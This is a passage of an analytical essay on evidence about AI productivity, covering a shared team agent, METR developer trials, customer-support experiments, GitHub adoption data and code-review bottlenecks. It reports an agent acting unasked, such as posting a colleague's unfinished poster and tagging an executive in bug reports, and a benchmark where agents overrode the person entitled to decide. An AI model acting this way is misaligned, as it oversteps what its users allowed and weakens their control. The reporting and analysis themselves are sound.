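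The agent had its own account and could join a team's chats and open its shared documents and bug reports. Team members could give it jobs, but it also acted without being asked, for example by filing a bug after reading about a problem in the chat, scheduling a meeting, or sending someone a private message about their tone. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams and deliberately included people who disliked the agent. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and four had used it for only a week.

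One user called the agent a "lifesaver". It summarised long discussions and took over administrative work. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and everyone had overlooked. The lead approved the document. The agent also persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread, and it found a bug in a way that one user thought no human would have tried.

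Its mistakes were often about what colleagues wanted, which nobody had written down:

| What the agent did | What it had missed |
|---|---|
| Posted a link to an unfinished poster when someone asked how it was going | The poster's owner didn't want anyone to see it yet |
| Left many comments on documents that disagreed with each other | Some were older versions, not errors |
| Tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports | Executives don't fix routine bugs |
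| Offered to arrange a meeting during a lively debate | The people involved were happy to keep arguing |
| Reacted to a request for help | Colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it |

These mistakes waste a lot of time because they reach people who didn't request the work. With an ordinary assistant, the person who requests the work also checks it, and can stop if the checking takes too long. The agent's comments on old documents interrupted several developers' work for part of a morning. If a mistaken comment takes five minutes to read and dismiss and twelve people receive it, the team loses an hour. A shared agent can therefore save time for the person who used it but take more time from the team than it saves.

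Permissions would have prevented some of this but not all. The agent was allowed to open the poster, and a program can't easily tell that the poster's owner considered it private for now. The developers separated the agent's private conversations from its group chats so that it couldn't repeat in public what someone had told it alone. Some users then complained that the agent could no longer do what a good project manager would, which is act on things they had told it privately.

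People also disagreed about the agent's friendly manner. An engineering lead once told it, in front of the team, to stop talking. It replied in a private message that it would prefer such feedback "offline". One colleague was impressed and decided that it had feelings. Another user wanted no praise or excitement from it. Some found the private messages about tone unsettling, and one felt they had to be "super positive all the time". Others moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats that the agent couldn't read.

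How the agent was introduced affected how much users tolerated. Those who felt they had chosen to experiment with it forgave its early mistakes, while one who felt it had been "thrust upon us" objected to nearly everything it did on its own initiative. Several users compared it to a new employee, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. Qadri and colleagues recommend releasing an agent's powers gradually in the same way. That seems sensible, although they didn't test it, and the agent's uneven abilities could make it harder. One user pointed out that it was very good at some things and very bad at others, so success at easy tasks may be weaker evidence of its other abilities than it would be for a person.

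The study is good evidence of how a shared agent can go wrong, but it doesn't show whether the teams got more done. The researchers relied on interviews and say they weren't evaluating the agent as a finished product. One user suspected their team had begun to use its group chat less, but nobody measured this. *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 student teams with an AI teammate for five weeks. It relied partly on counting the kinds of words people used, which can't distinguish praise for the agent from cheerfulness about something else.

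*CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated organisation, where failures are easier to count. In 309 failed checks, agents put their own judgement above that of the person entitled to decide. In another 271, they knew the rule or who was in charge but gave in to pressure from somebody else. Training agents to be more deferential could reduce the first problem and worsen the second.

### Mollick's argument about single-user products

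Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, argues that AI is still a "single-player" technology, in which one person works with one AI or directs many agents. In his view, a company that gives 10,000 employees a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation. He reports that in almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive within a year, but the company as a whole has not. These teams have also caused conflict with departments such as legal and marketing.

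This account comes largely from conversations with executives, who may remember the most impressive teams and forget those that tried the same thing and failed. Mollick gives no measurements to support the multiples. The claim that a few small teams now work much faster is plausible. It is more speculative to say that single-user products are a large part of why their companies haven't sped up, since slow legal reviews or disputes over who decides would hold a company back whatever software it used.

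Mollick's own team uses Claude Tag, an Anthropic product launched in June 2026 that adds Claude to a team's channels in the messaging service Slack. He found that nobody knew whether it was an assistant, a colleague or a coordinator. Everyone gave it instructions, and it produced a lot of material, with confusing results. A user in the Google study similarly complained that the agent tested there was like an intern with nine people telling it what to do.

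Better instructions could settle whose orders come first, but Mollick thinks the harder problem is that models don't weigh social situations as people do. When a model needs something, for example, it tends to go back to whoever started the task instead of finding the right person. Mollick also cites the Google study as showing that the agent got a lot of work done, but the study's interviews can't support a claim that strong.

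AI companies see a market for agents that teams share. Anthropic's *Why multiplayer AI matters*, a lesson in the company's training course, teaches teams to move from using AI individually to using agents in a shared workspace. But much of what people currently want from AI doesn't need a shared workspace. Someone who asks for advice or wants a paragraph edited can judge the answer alone, and may prefer that colleagues don't see the question. The case for shared agents is stronger for work that already passes between people, where one employee's private AI has no access to what another's has done. A direct test would randomly assign teams to either a shared agent or private accounts with the same model, then compare the finished work.

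## Time saved after checking and correcting

Researchers have already run randomised tests on people working alone. In most of these tests, they randomly decide whether a person may use AI for a task, then measure how long the whole task takes. That time includes instructing the AI, waiting for it, and checking and correcting its work, so the researchers don't have to estimate the time for each step separately, as they would with the formula for net benefit.

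### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. On average, the developers had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on from their own project and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.

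The tasks were defined before a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. This order matters because AI can change what counts as a task. If a tool makes it easy to split one change into three, a developer can finish more tasks without getting more done.

When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could use other tools or none. They submitted their code for the project's usual review and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes the reviewer requested. In most cases, the reported time therefore included the work needed to meet the project's standard for accepting code.

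The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The trial estimates

*S* = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative value means AI saves time. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. In other words, tasks took longer when developers could use AI. The simple ratio of the two averages was even higher, at +34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

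The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a reduction of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%. In a post about how it publicised the trial, METR (2025) says it has stronger evidence for this gap between belief and measurement than for the slowdown. The end of the interval most favourable to AI is close to no change in time, which is still far from the speedup the developers believed they had.

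The slowdown is also weak evidence about other programmers. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumes that effects vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial could plausibly give any result from −55% to +193%, even with no progress in AI. Becker and colleagues think the same tools could substantially speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

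### Where the developers' time went

The developers recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled the developers' activity in steps of about ten seconds, across 84 hours of video from 74 tasks. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often.

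Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of the time, and waiting took 4%. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, those shares come to about 11 and 5 minutes. Prompting and the extra idle time added to that, and the time saved on coding and searching was too small to offset the total.

The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to its code. The researchers considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found supporting evidence for five, including this unreliability. Two others were the size and complexity of the projects and their reliance on knowledge that nobody had written down. The fourth was how well the developers already knew their code, and the slowdown was larger on the issues they knew best. The fifth was overconfidence, since people who expect a tool to save time will keep using it on tasks where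 it doesn't.

Lack of practice seems less likely to explain the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But these comparisons split a small sample into smaller groups, and Becker and colleagues call them speculative.

The developers may also have done more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, which could mean extra features and tests or just wordier code. But extra features don't seem to explain the slowdown, because developers who let their tasks grow slowed down less than the rest.

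### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when programmers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report results from 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten had taken part in the first trial. The table shows the results of both trials converted into minutes.

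| Trial | Developers | Minutes with AI, for a task that takes 100 without | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 96 | 85 to 109 |

The later estimates are speedups of 18% and 4%, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more. The evidence is weak mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

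To join the trial, developers had to agree to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused. One participant compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Those who joined could still choose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

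A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial measures no saving.

Developers could also drop a task after the coin flip. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly dropped the long ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is. For these reasons, METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time AI saved these developers.

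Some developers started other work while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken, which could bias the result in either direction. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, for instance with more or fewer tests. The developer in the example saves 18 hours only if they would otherwise have done the tenth task by hand. If they would have skipped it, they have spent two hours and gained a finished task that may be worth much less than 20 hours of work. Developers told METR that they took on different kinds of tasks when they had agents.

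*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. The speedup was 6% across the whole sample and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. TFD calculated that the overall speedup would be about 20% if half of the developers and half of the tasks were missing, and if AI would have helped with them about as much as in the most favourable cases in the sample.

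TFD deliberately leaned towards high numbers and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. Still, 20% is far below the very high speedups some developers report. The calculation can't rule out those speedups, because the missing cases may be more extreme than any in the data. For a single task like the one in the example, taking 2 hours instead of 20 is a 90% saving.

### Comparing a newer model with an older one

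One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI and vary the model, so that nobody has to work by hand. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model, run as fast as possible. Because METR set the task, participants could not withhold it.

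People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

That figure compares two models and doesn't measure how much time either saves over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had slowed people down by 19%, as the early-2025 tools did, the work would take 6.7 hours without AI, and Fable 5 would save 2.3 hours. If Opus 4.6 had instead halved the time, which is equally compatible with the pilot's results, the work would take 16 hours without AI, and Fable 5 would save 11.6.

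A 1.8-fold speedup also doesn't mean the final scripts were 1.8 times as fast. Optimisation usually gets harder as easy improvements run out. If the people using Opus 4.6 made little progress in their last three hours, a small lead in quality would be enough for the others to match their final result hours earlier.

The task also suits AI agents because anyone can check a faster script by timing it, provided it still trains the model properly. Checking takes much longer when a maintainer has to read the code. Data from public software projects show no comparable gain. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found that losing and regaining Fable 5 barely changed the share of developers' pull requests that were merged. But that share had little room to rise, because it was already above 90% and the developers merged nearly all of the pull requests themselves. Most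 of the developers had also switched to Opus 4.8, a stronger alternative than Opus 4.6.

### Customer support

Some of the earliest field evidence on language models comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an assistant, built on an early GPT model, that helped technical-support staff answer business customers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the staff resolved more problems per hour with the assistant, and that the less skilled and less experienced gained most. One likely reason is that the assistant passed on the methods of the best workers. Customer satisfaction changed little on average.

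Ni and colleagues ran a larger randomised test with the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The company gave 2,895 of 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job, an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it. The test took place in January and February 2024, so the assistant was much weaker than current ones.

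Access to the assistant reduced the time taken to identify the problem by 7.9%, but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1%. The average chat lasted nearly eight minutes, and identifying the problem took 36 seconds, so the assistant saved about three seconds on that step and five seconds overall. Even a far better diagnosis tool couldn't have shortened the chats much, because most of the time was spent on other things, such as waiting for the customer to reply or for a seller to approve a refund.

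Workers also used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat, rather than in none, would shorten chats by 4.1%, or about 19 seconds. The labour saved would be smaller, because workers handled between two and three chats at once, so a chat that ends five seconds earlier probably frees about two seconds of a worker's attention.

Customers rated workers who had the assistant slightly higher, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Alibaba treats a repeat contact as a sign that the first chat didn't solve the problem. A company that looked only at speed and ratings would have concluded that its service had improved, although its workers were solving no more problems at the first attempt.

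### Who gains most

At Alibaba, the workers with the lowest ratings before the trial gained the most, as in the earlier support study. The top fifth finished chats faster, but customers rated them lower and came back more often. When these workers used the assistant, they spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly, which suggests that it interrupted a routine that had been working well. They were the best of a group of beginners, so the result may not apply to veterans. Alibaba's system also assigns customers partly by workers' past performance, so the top workers may have had different chats from the rest.

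In another experiment, Gálvez and Lombardi (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. People at all education levels did better with AI, and those with less education improved substantially more. Education still affected how well people did in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the assistant had not removed the gap in skill.

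If instructing and checking an AI takes everyone the same time, beginners save more because they take longer to do the task by hand. Suppose this overhead is 20 minutes, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time and the person does the task by hand when it fails. An expert who needs 30 minutes by hand finishes in 23 on average and saves 7. A beginner who needs 90 minutes finishes in 29 and saves 61. The experienced developers in METR's first trial resembled the expert, since they already knew where to make a change and could often write it in less time than it took to explain.

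The example assumes that the beginner can check the work as quickly and as well as the expert, which is often false. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject either with a language model or with traditional materials. The model helped on average. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and verifying them predicted who benefited, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. Giving participants diagrams of how the subject's concepts fit together made results more even, perhaps because beginners could check answers against them.

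AI therefore probably saves the most time for people who would be slow at a task by hand but can tell whether the result is right. One example is a manager who can't program but knows what a correct sales chart looks like. A beginner who can't recognise a wrong answer may finish just as quickly but pass the mistake on to somebody else.

### Why AI feels faster than it is

The developers in METR's first trial could use AI on an average of eight or nine tasks each, and afterwards still misjudged whether it had saved them time. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error on much smaller tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medallists. The study asked one group to predict how long the tasks would take and timed another group doing them alone or with a chatbot.

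| | Predicted seconds | Actual seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

Participants predicted their own speed well but thought the chatbot would be twice as fast as it was. They seem to have overlooked the time it takes to use one. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, more than they had expected the whole job to take with the chatbot, and dealing with the response took another 38. On the easier half of the jobs, people with AI were ten seconds slower than people without it. The optimism was specific to AI, since participants expected help from another person to save only about 11 seconds.

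Effort may be one source of the confusion, because an easier task can seem shorter. People who used the chatbot rated the work as less demanding, at 1.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.4 for those who worked alone. Some of METR's developers also said that working with AI took less effort, though METR found no clear evidence that they were knowingly trading speed for ease. Less effort is a benefit in its own right, and *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) argues that completion time alone is not enough to measure efficiency. None of METR's trials would count the benefit to a programmer who takes the same two hours but is less tired afterwards.

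A little experience with AI didn't correct the error. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had people do two jobs either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for later jobs. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of those jobs, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were more likely to believe it was faster.

One reason may be that someone who has just finished a task with AI usually doesn't know how long it would have taken by hand, and can't learn this from the next task because it is a different one. Keeping records may not help much, because a precise estimate requires many tasks. METR's first trial had 246 tasks, and its confidence interval for the change in completion time was still 37 percentage points wide. An interval usually narrows with the square root of the number of tasks, so with 25 tasks it would be roughly three times as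 wide. A developer who carefully timed a month's work might therefore be unable to tell a 20% speedup from a 20% slowdown.

People's estimates contain some information. METR's developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They may also have some idea of where AI helps. In the late-2025 data, TFD found a speedup of 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger. Developers may therefore be better at judging which tasks to give to AI than at estimating how much time it saves.

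Survey results also depend on whether the question asks about speed or value. In a 2026 survey of people who use AI tools, METR asked separately how much longer the same tasks would take without AI and how much more useful the person's work had become overall. The two answers can differ widely. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard they would never have built by hand might truthfully report a large speedup, even if the dashboard is of little use to anyone.

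## From faster tasks to finished products

Experiments on single tasks, such as fixing a bug or answering a customer, leave out most of what it takes to finish a product. If a programmer writes code four times as fast, somebody still has to review it, test it with users and decide when to release it, so the product may come out only slightly sooner.

Software is a good field for measuring this because GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code, records each stage of the work. Developers save a batch of related changes as a *commit* and group commits into a *pull request* for review. Each project has its own *repository*, and its developers publish numbered versions, called *releases*.

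### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of AI coding tools, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code, which appeared in early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take on a whole task and submit a pull request.

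The table shows how much each tool increased a developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is a check using Docker, a software-packaging tool that contains no AI.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 68% |
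| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 22% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 12% |

Demirer and colleagues add these effects together. Autocomplete raises commits by about 40%, autocomplete and interactive agents raise them by 140%, and adding autonomous agents brings the increase to 180%. With all three, the number of projects a developer works on rises by only 50%, and releases rise by only 30%. Autonomous agents add nothing to the increase in releases because they could not publish a release themselves. The totals combine separate estimates, since the researchers didn't follow one group of developers through all three generations.

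The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 50 to 100. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter, who had been making about three-quarters of all commits. Weighting each group by its earlier output gives an increase of about 70% instead of 109%. In a different calculation in the appendix, which compares average output within groups, the most active tenth made only 12% more commits and no more releases.

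### How the researchers compared like with like

People often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy anyway, which can make the tool look more effective than it is. To account for this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of the tools but was active on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier. The two had made a similar number of commits over the preceding 11 weeks. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10 while the match goes from 4 to 5, the estimated effect is 10/4 − 5/4 = 1.25, or 125%.

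Taking the matches from a year earlier avoids two problems. Some developers who seem not to use AI in 2025 may use it privately, and those who really don't may be less active for other reasons. Before adoption, the two groups' output moved in parallel. The estimate for autocomplete is also fairly close to the 26% that earlier field experiments found.

Docker adoption provides a check on whether busy periods still distort the results. Adopters' commits jumped at first, then settled at 23% above the expected level. That is far below the 109% for interactive agents, so the agents probably caused most of that increase. The check is less reassuring for autocomplete, whose results in the table are similar to Docker's, and for releases. Docker's adopters published 12% more releases, compared with 10% for autocomplete and 20% for interactive agents. Docker may itself help people publish software,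 but if it doesn't, a good part of the 30% increase in releases comes from busy periods rather than AI.

Releases are a difficult measure for other reasons too. The researchers could include only the 2,800 of 17,346 Claude Code adopters who had published a release shortly before adopting it. If these are mostly busy developers, who gained less at other stages as well, part of the drop from commits to releases comes from comparing different groups of people. This can't explain the drop from commits to repositories, because those figures cover almost the same developers. A count of releases also ignores what is in them, so a developer who publishes monthly could put twice as many features into each version without raising the count.

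The data cover only public code. The researchers checked their method and found that it identified 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, though it captured 73% of those people's use. They could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The developers had adopted their agents by the end of 2025, before the current models came out.

### A formula for the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a standard economic formula. At each stage, output *Y* combines the work arriving from the stage before, *X*, with the human effort available at this stage, *H*:

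*Y* = (*aX*ᵏ + (1 − *a*)*H*ᵏ)¹ᐟᵏ, where *k* = (*s* − 1)/*s*.

Here *a* is the weight on the incoming work, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *s* is above 1, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of reviewers. If *s* is close to zero, the scarcer input limits output, as when a factory has 100 bicycle frames but wheels for only 40. The researchers estimate *s* at 0.25, so *k* is −3.

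As an illustration, suppose *a* is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output becomes

(0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5)⁻¹ᐟ³ = 1.21,

an increase of 21%. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, because the first term can't fall below zero. If the work then goes through a second stage of the same kind, again with no extra human effort, the 21% shrinks to about 9%, and a third stage would leave about 4%. Doubling both code and human effort would double the output.

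The values that best fit the autocomplete data are 0.25 for *s* and 0.75 for *a*. With these values and the 228% increase in lines of code, the calculated gains are close to the measured ones.

| Stage | Gain from the formula | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Repositories | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The model fits well, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five results. The researchers used only the autocomplete data because autocomplete helps with a single stage, writing lines. Docker's adopters showed a broadly similar pattern without any AI, so the value of 0.25 may partly reflect how busy periods appear on GitHub. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output, since a tool can produce longer code that does nothing more. This matters because the largest drop is from lines to files. Demirer and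 colleagues call the model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive. The evidence that gains shrink between writing code and publishing it is stronger than the evidence for any particular elasticity.

The fitted formula also fails for agents. With *a* at 0.75, it limits the increase in the number of files to 59%, however much extra code is written, but interactive agents raised the number by 187%. The researchers infer that agents also help directly with later stages. Autonomous agents, which can open pull requests themselves, likewise increased pull requests by more than they increased commits.

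### O-rings and weak links

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models this kind of limit in production, where a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the whole product. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product works only when three steps all go right, and each independently does so 80% of the time, about 51% of the products will work. An AI that performs one step perfectly raises this to 64%, and any further improvement has to come from the other two steps.

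Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, developed the related idea of *weak links*, in which a problem anywhere in a production chain can reduce the final output. His working paper *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* uses it to help explain why the richest countries produce more than 50 times as much per person as the poorest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the idea to AI, noting that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

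Kremer's model is about mistakes and Jones's is about scarce inputs, but both imply that the value of improving one step depends on the others. Jones shows that if *s* is 0.5, fully automating tasks that account for a share *v* of spending multiplies output by at most

1/(1 − *v*).

If writing code were 30% of a software company's spending, unlimited free code would raise its output by at most 43%. If *s* were 0.25, the limit would be about 13%. The time spent explaining and checking sets a similar limit for the expense claim described earlier.

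### More apps, but no more use

Published software may go unused, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four online marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

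The researchers then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months. The totals didn't rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. A growing share of products found almost no audience. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

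Demirer and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit. Suppose the number of new iPhone apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number reaching that modest audience would still rise by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. An app built for a club of eight people would also count as a failure by this measure, even if they used it every week. But the totals are good evidence against a wave of popular new apps, at least in the first year or so of coding agents.

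The data can't show why total use stayed flat. The additional apps may be worse, because polishing an app and finding out what people want take longer than writing a first version. Or they may be just as good but compete for the same limited attention. If so, faster reviewing and releasing wouldn't increase total use either.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools and didn't limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 of the company's developers, covering January 2024 to April 2026.

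The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase AI caused, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By this method, AI led developers to open about 1.5 times as many pull requests. The rest of the increase reached all developers at about the same time, and AI may or may not have caused it. The true effect could therefore be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times, though some of the researchers' other methods give lower figures.

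The gains were uneven. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came with heavier use. The quarter of developers who used AI most opened about three times as many pull requests as before, from the first month after adoption to the ninth, while light users gained nothing. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers in large, mature projects. Average monthly spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer.

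When a target is public, people may raise the number without doing more work, for example by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers added more features and bug fixes as well as routine maintenance, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. But wordier AI code would also make pull requests longer, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

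Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of people reviewing code rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

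The company's overall times recovered because more pull requests skipped the queue for careful human review, not because people got faster at it. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, at least 114 hours at the peak, and still at least about 73 hours in 2026.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers who submitted AI-written changes did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that quality stayed the same, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and fewer people were reading the code. The revert rate also doesn't capture code that works but will be hard to change later.

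Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few very active people may account for it. In one group with especially strong signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

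### How the two results fit together

Pull requests can double at one company while releases rise 30% across GitHub, because a pull request is a middle stage between writing code and releasing it. In the GitHub data, interactive agents raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. At the same ratio, doubling the company's pull requests would have produced roughly a third more releases. That is only a guess, since He and colleagues had no data on releases, and a company that sells online software may update it continuously instead of publishing numbered versions.

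The company also changed the conditions that the formula holds fixed. It added reviewers and reduced human review per change, so more code could get through. Without these steps, merged pull requests would probably have grown more slowly. Neither study measures what the changes did or how many faults they contained, so we can't tell whether customers received twice as much value.

The studies differ on why the gains grew. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect among developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change during the period, showed no such rise, so they credit better models more than practice. At the company, developers gained more as they used AI more, and AI users gained no clear advantage over non-users after new models came out. But by the last of those releases, only 36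 developers still had a month without AI, too few for a reliable comparison. People may also use AI more because the models have improved, in which case both explanations are partly right.

### What could loosen the limit

Better code would help even if reviewers worked as before. In the GitHub model, AI output counts only to the extent that a person reviews it, so halving the review each change needs lets the same people approve twice as many changes. This benefit depends on reviewers knowing which changes they can safely read quickly.

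AI reviewers could further reduce the human work, and at the company they already comment on most changes. But they may approve bad work, as the AI judge of freelance projects often did. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that nobody reads. A company could reasonably skip human review for a spelling correction on a help page, but not for a change to how the product charges customers.

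Companies can also move people to the stages where work piles up. Suppose each change takes an hour to write and an hour to review, and two people each work 40 hours a week. If one only writes and the other only reviews, they finish 40 changes a week. When AI halves the writing time, they still finish 40, because the reviewer has no more hours. If both people do both jobs, they can finish 53. If writing took no time, they could finish 80.

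The same advice follows from the formula. In the earlier illustration, 20% more human effort raises output by 8% before AI doubles the supply of code and by 17% afterwards. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer suggests smaller teams and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. Demirer also suggests using AI to summarise meetings and cut the paperwork around approvals. These suggestions follow from the bottleneck argument, but his study didn't test them.

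Some of the gap may close with time. Releases increased gradually after developers adopted agents, and the company needed ten months to approach its target. New apps also need time to find users and improve in response to complaints, and the marketplace data cover barely a year of apps released since coding agents arrived. The gap won't close where customers don't want more software. A company with such customers might instead use AI to make the same product with less work, a benefit that wouldn't show up in counts of releases or downloads.

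## How fast usefulness is growing

Data on releases and downloads cover only software, and mostly the coding agents of 2025. For other kinds of work, several organisations test successive generations of models on the same professional tasks, while economists track users, revenue and output. These measures have grown at very different speeds, largely because each covers a different stage between what a model can do and what people gain from it.

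### Paid freelance projects

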